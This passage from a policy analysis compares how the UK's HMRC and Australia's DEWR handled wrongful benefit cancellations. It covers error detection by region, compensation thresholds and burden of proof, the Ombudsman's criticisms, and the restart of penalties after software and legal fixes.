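The agency can find a shared cause by grouping outcomes as well as by reading files. For example, Marks (2026), chief executive of the tax authority HMRC, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that HMRC had sent Child Benefit enquiries to 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, of whom 744 (90%) turned out to be eligible. In the rest of the UK the share was about 60%. Breaking down the results by region in the first weeks might have led HMRC to the problem with journeys through Dublin much sooner.

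Restoring payments first is the most contentious step, because some of the money will go to people who aren't entitled to it. Let s be the share of affected people who are entitled, H the harm of leaving one of them without a month's payment, and B the cost of a month's payment to someone who isn't. Restoring everyone's payments does less harm when

s × H > (1 − s) × B, or s > B / (B + H)

If H is $1,000 and B is $600, and none of the $600 is recovered, the threshold is 37.5%. At HMRC, 61% of the families in closed enquiries were eligible. In Australia, a government review recommended compensation for 68% of the people whose payments the government had unlawfully cancelled. Both percentages are well above the threshold, though an agency would have to choose its own value for H.

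### Who has to prove the loss

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) reviewed all 985 unlawful cancellations, which affected 964 people. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an officer had lawfully considered their case. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. Of the 313 people not recommended for compensation, only 54 had sent more information for a second review. As with appeals, those who sent nothing may still have lost something.

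DEWR took this approach because the government's compensation scheme requires it to consider each person's actual loss. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the approach neither fair nor reasonable. DEWR had unlawfully stopped everybody's money, whatever a lawful decision might have been, and some people now had to find evidence from three years earlier to prove their losses. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to make a separate claim. Many were badly placed to do this, since 24% had a recorded difficulty such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of the people using the employment service.

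DEWR's letters made its decisions harder to check, because the first didn't give the date of the cancellation or the reason for it, and the one confirming compensation didn't state the amount. DEWR paused the cancellations in July 2024 but didn't announce this publicly until February 2025, and it didn't begin contacting the people affected until June. That February, Services Australia was still warning job seekers that they might lose their payments under the paused rule.

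DEWR accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), and the government funded compensation for other groups. The largest group is probably people whose payments the system cancelled for not meeting a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks. A software fault generally caused the system to cancel these payments too early, and compensation is now open for cancellations as far back as December 2020. The Ombudsman's report cites a *Guardian* analysis that found more than 300,000 illegal cancellations.

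The new process is better. Under DEWR's *Principles of compensation*, letters will explain what the cancellation was for and when it happened. People can claim all their losses at once, and the department intends not to ask for information it already has. According to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a written statement will usually be enough to claim the lost income support. Other losses of up to A$250 also need little evidence. DEWR began sending invitations in October 2026 and aims to assess each application within 90 days.

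But people still have to apply, so those who miss the email or distrust the department may get nothing. DEWR wants to consider whether each person had found a job, earned too much or received another benefit at the time (DEWR, *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). Paying everyone automatically would compensate some people who had lost nothing, but the government's own records should settle many of these questions, and DEWR could pay the clear cases without an application. The scheme covers non-financial loss only if it involves personal injury or damage to reputation, whereas the Ombudsman wanted DEWR to consider stress and trauma.

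### Restarting after the repair

In August 2026 DEWR's head, Duggan, promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* to resume penalties only when the software and the decision-making followed the law. DEWR has been mapping and testing the processes that can affect payments, and has agreed a protocol with Services Australia on who does what when the law changes. The penalty behind the 964 cases remains paused until people are making the decisions that the law requires a person to make, which DEWR expects in early 2027.

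According to DEWR, cancellations for missing a reconnection requirement resumed on 26 October 2026. That month, the department also began inviting claims for earlier cancellations of that kind. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government not to restart the cancellations, citing unresolved legal concerns and weak safeguards. The timing is hard to reconcile with the Ombudsman's advice. In his first report, he had recommended that DEWR correct the unlawful cancellations examined there before resuming such cancellations. In his second, he asked DEWR to consider both reports' recommendations when correcting the reconnection cases.

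HMRC restored payments faster. It apologised to the families it had confirmed as eligible and paid them everything they had missed, although Marks's letter mentions no compensation for other losses. The number of families found eligible was still rising in July 2026, when it reached about 14,400. The number found ineligible had fallen from 9,600 in February to 9,300, apparently because some families had successfully asked HMRC to reconsider. An agency should therefore keep its records searchable after it closes a case.

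HMRC opened almost 4,100 enquiries between the restart in March and late July. By then it had closed about 650, and almost half of those families were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. This figure is too early to use to judge the new process. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in November to 41% in February, probably because eligible families replied quickly while HMRC waited months for the others. If the new enquiries follow the same pattern, the final share will be more than half.

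HMRC now also leaves out claimants in Northern Ireland who left the UK through the Republic of Ireland. It is considering a longer search period, which caused trouble the first time, and has proposed two safeguards. The first would exclude absences from before the family's claim began. The second would stop HMRC from investigating the same person again over the same risk, which depends on an audit record of whom HMRC has already cleared and why.
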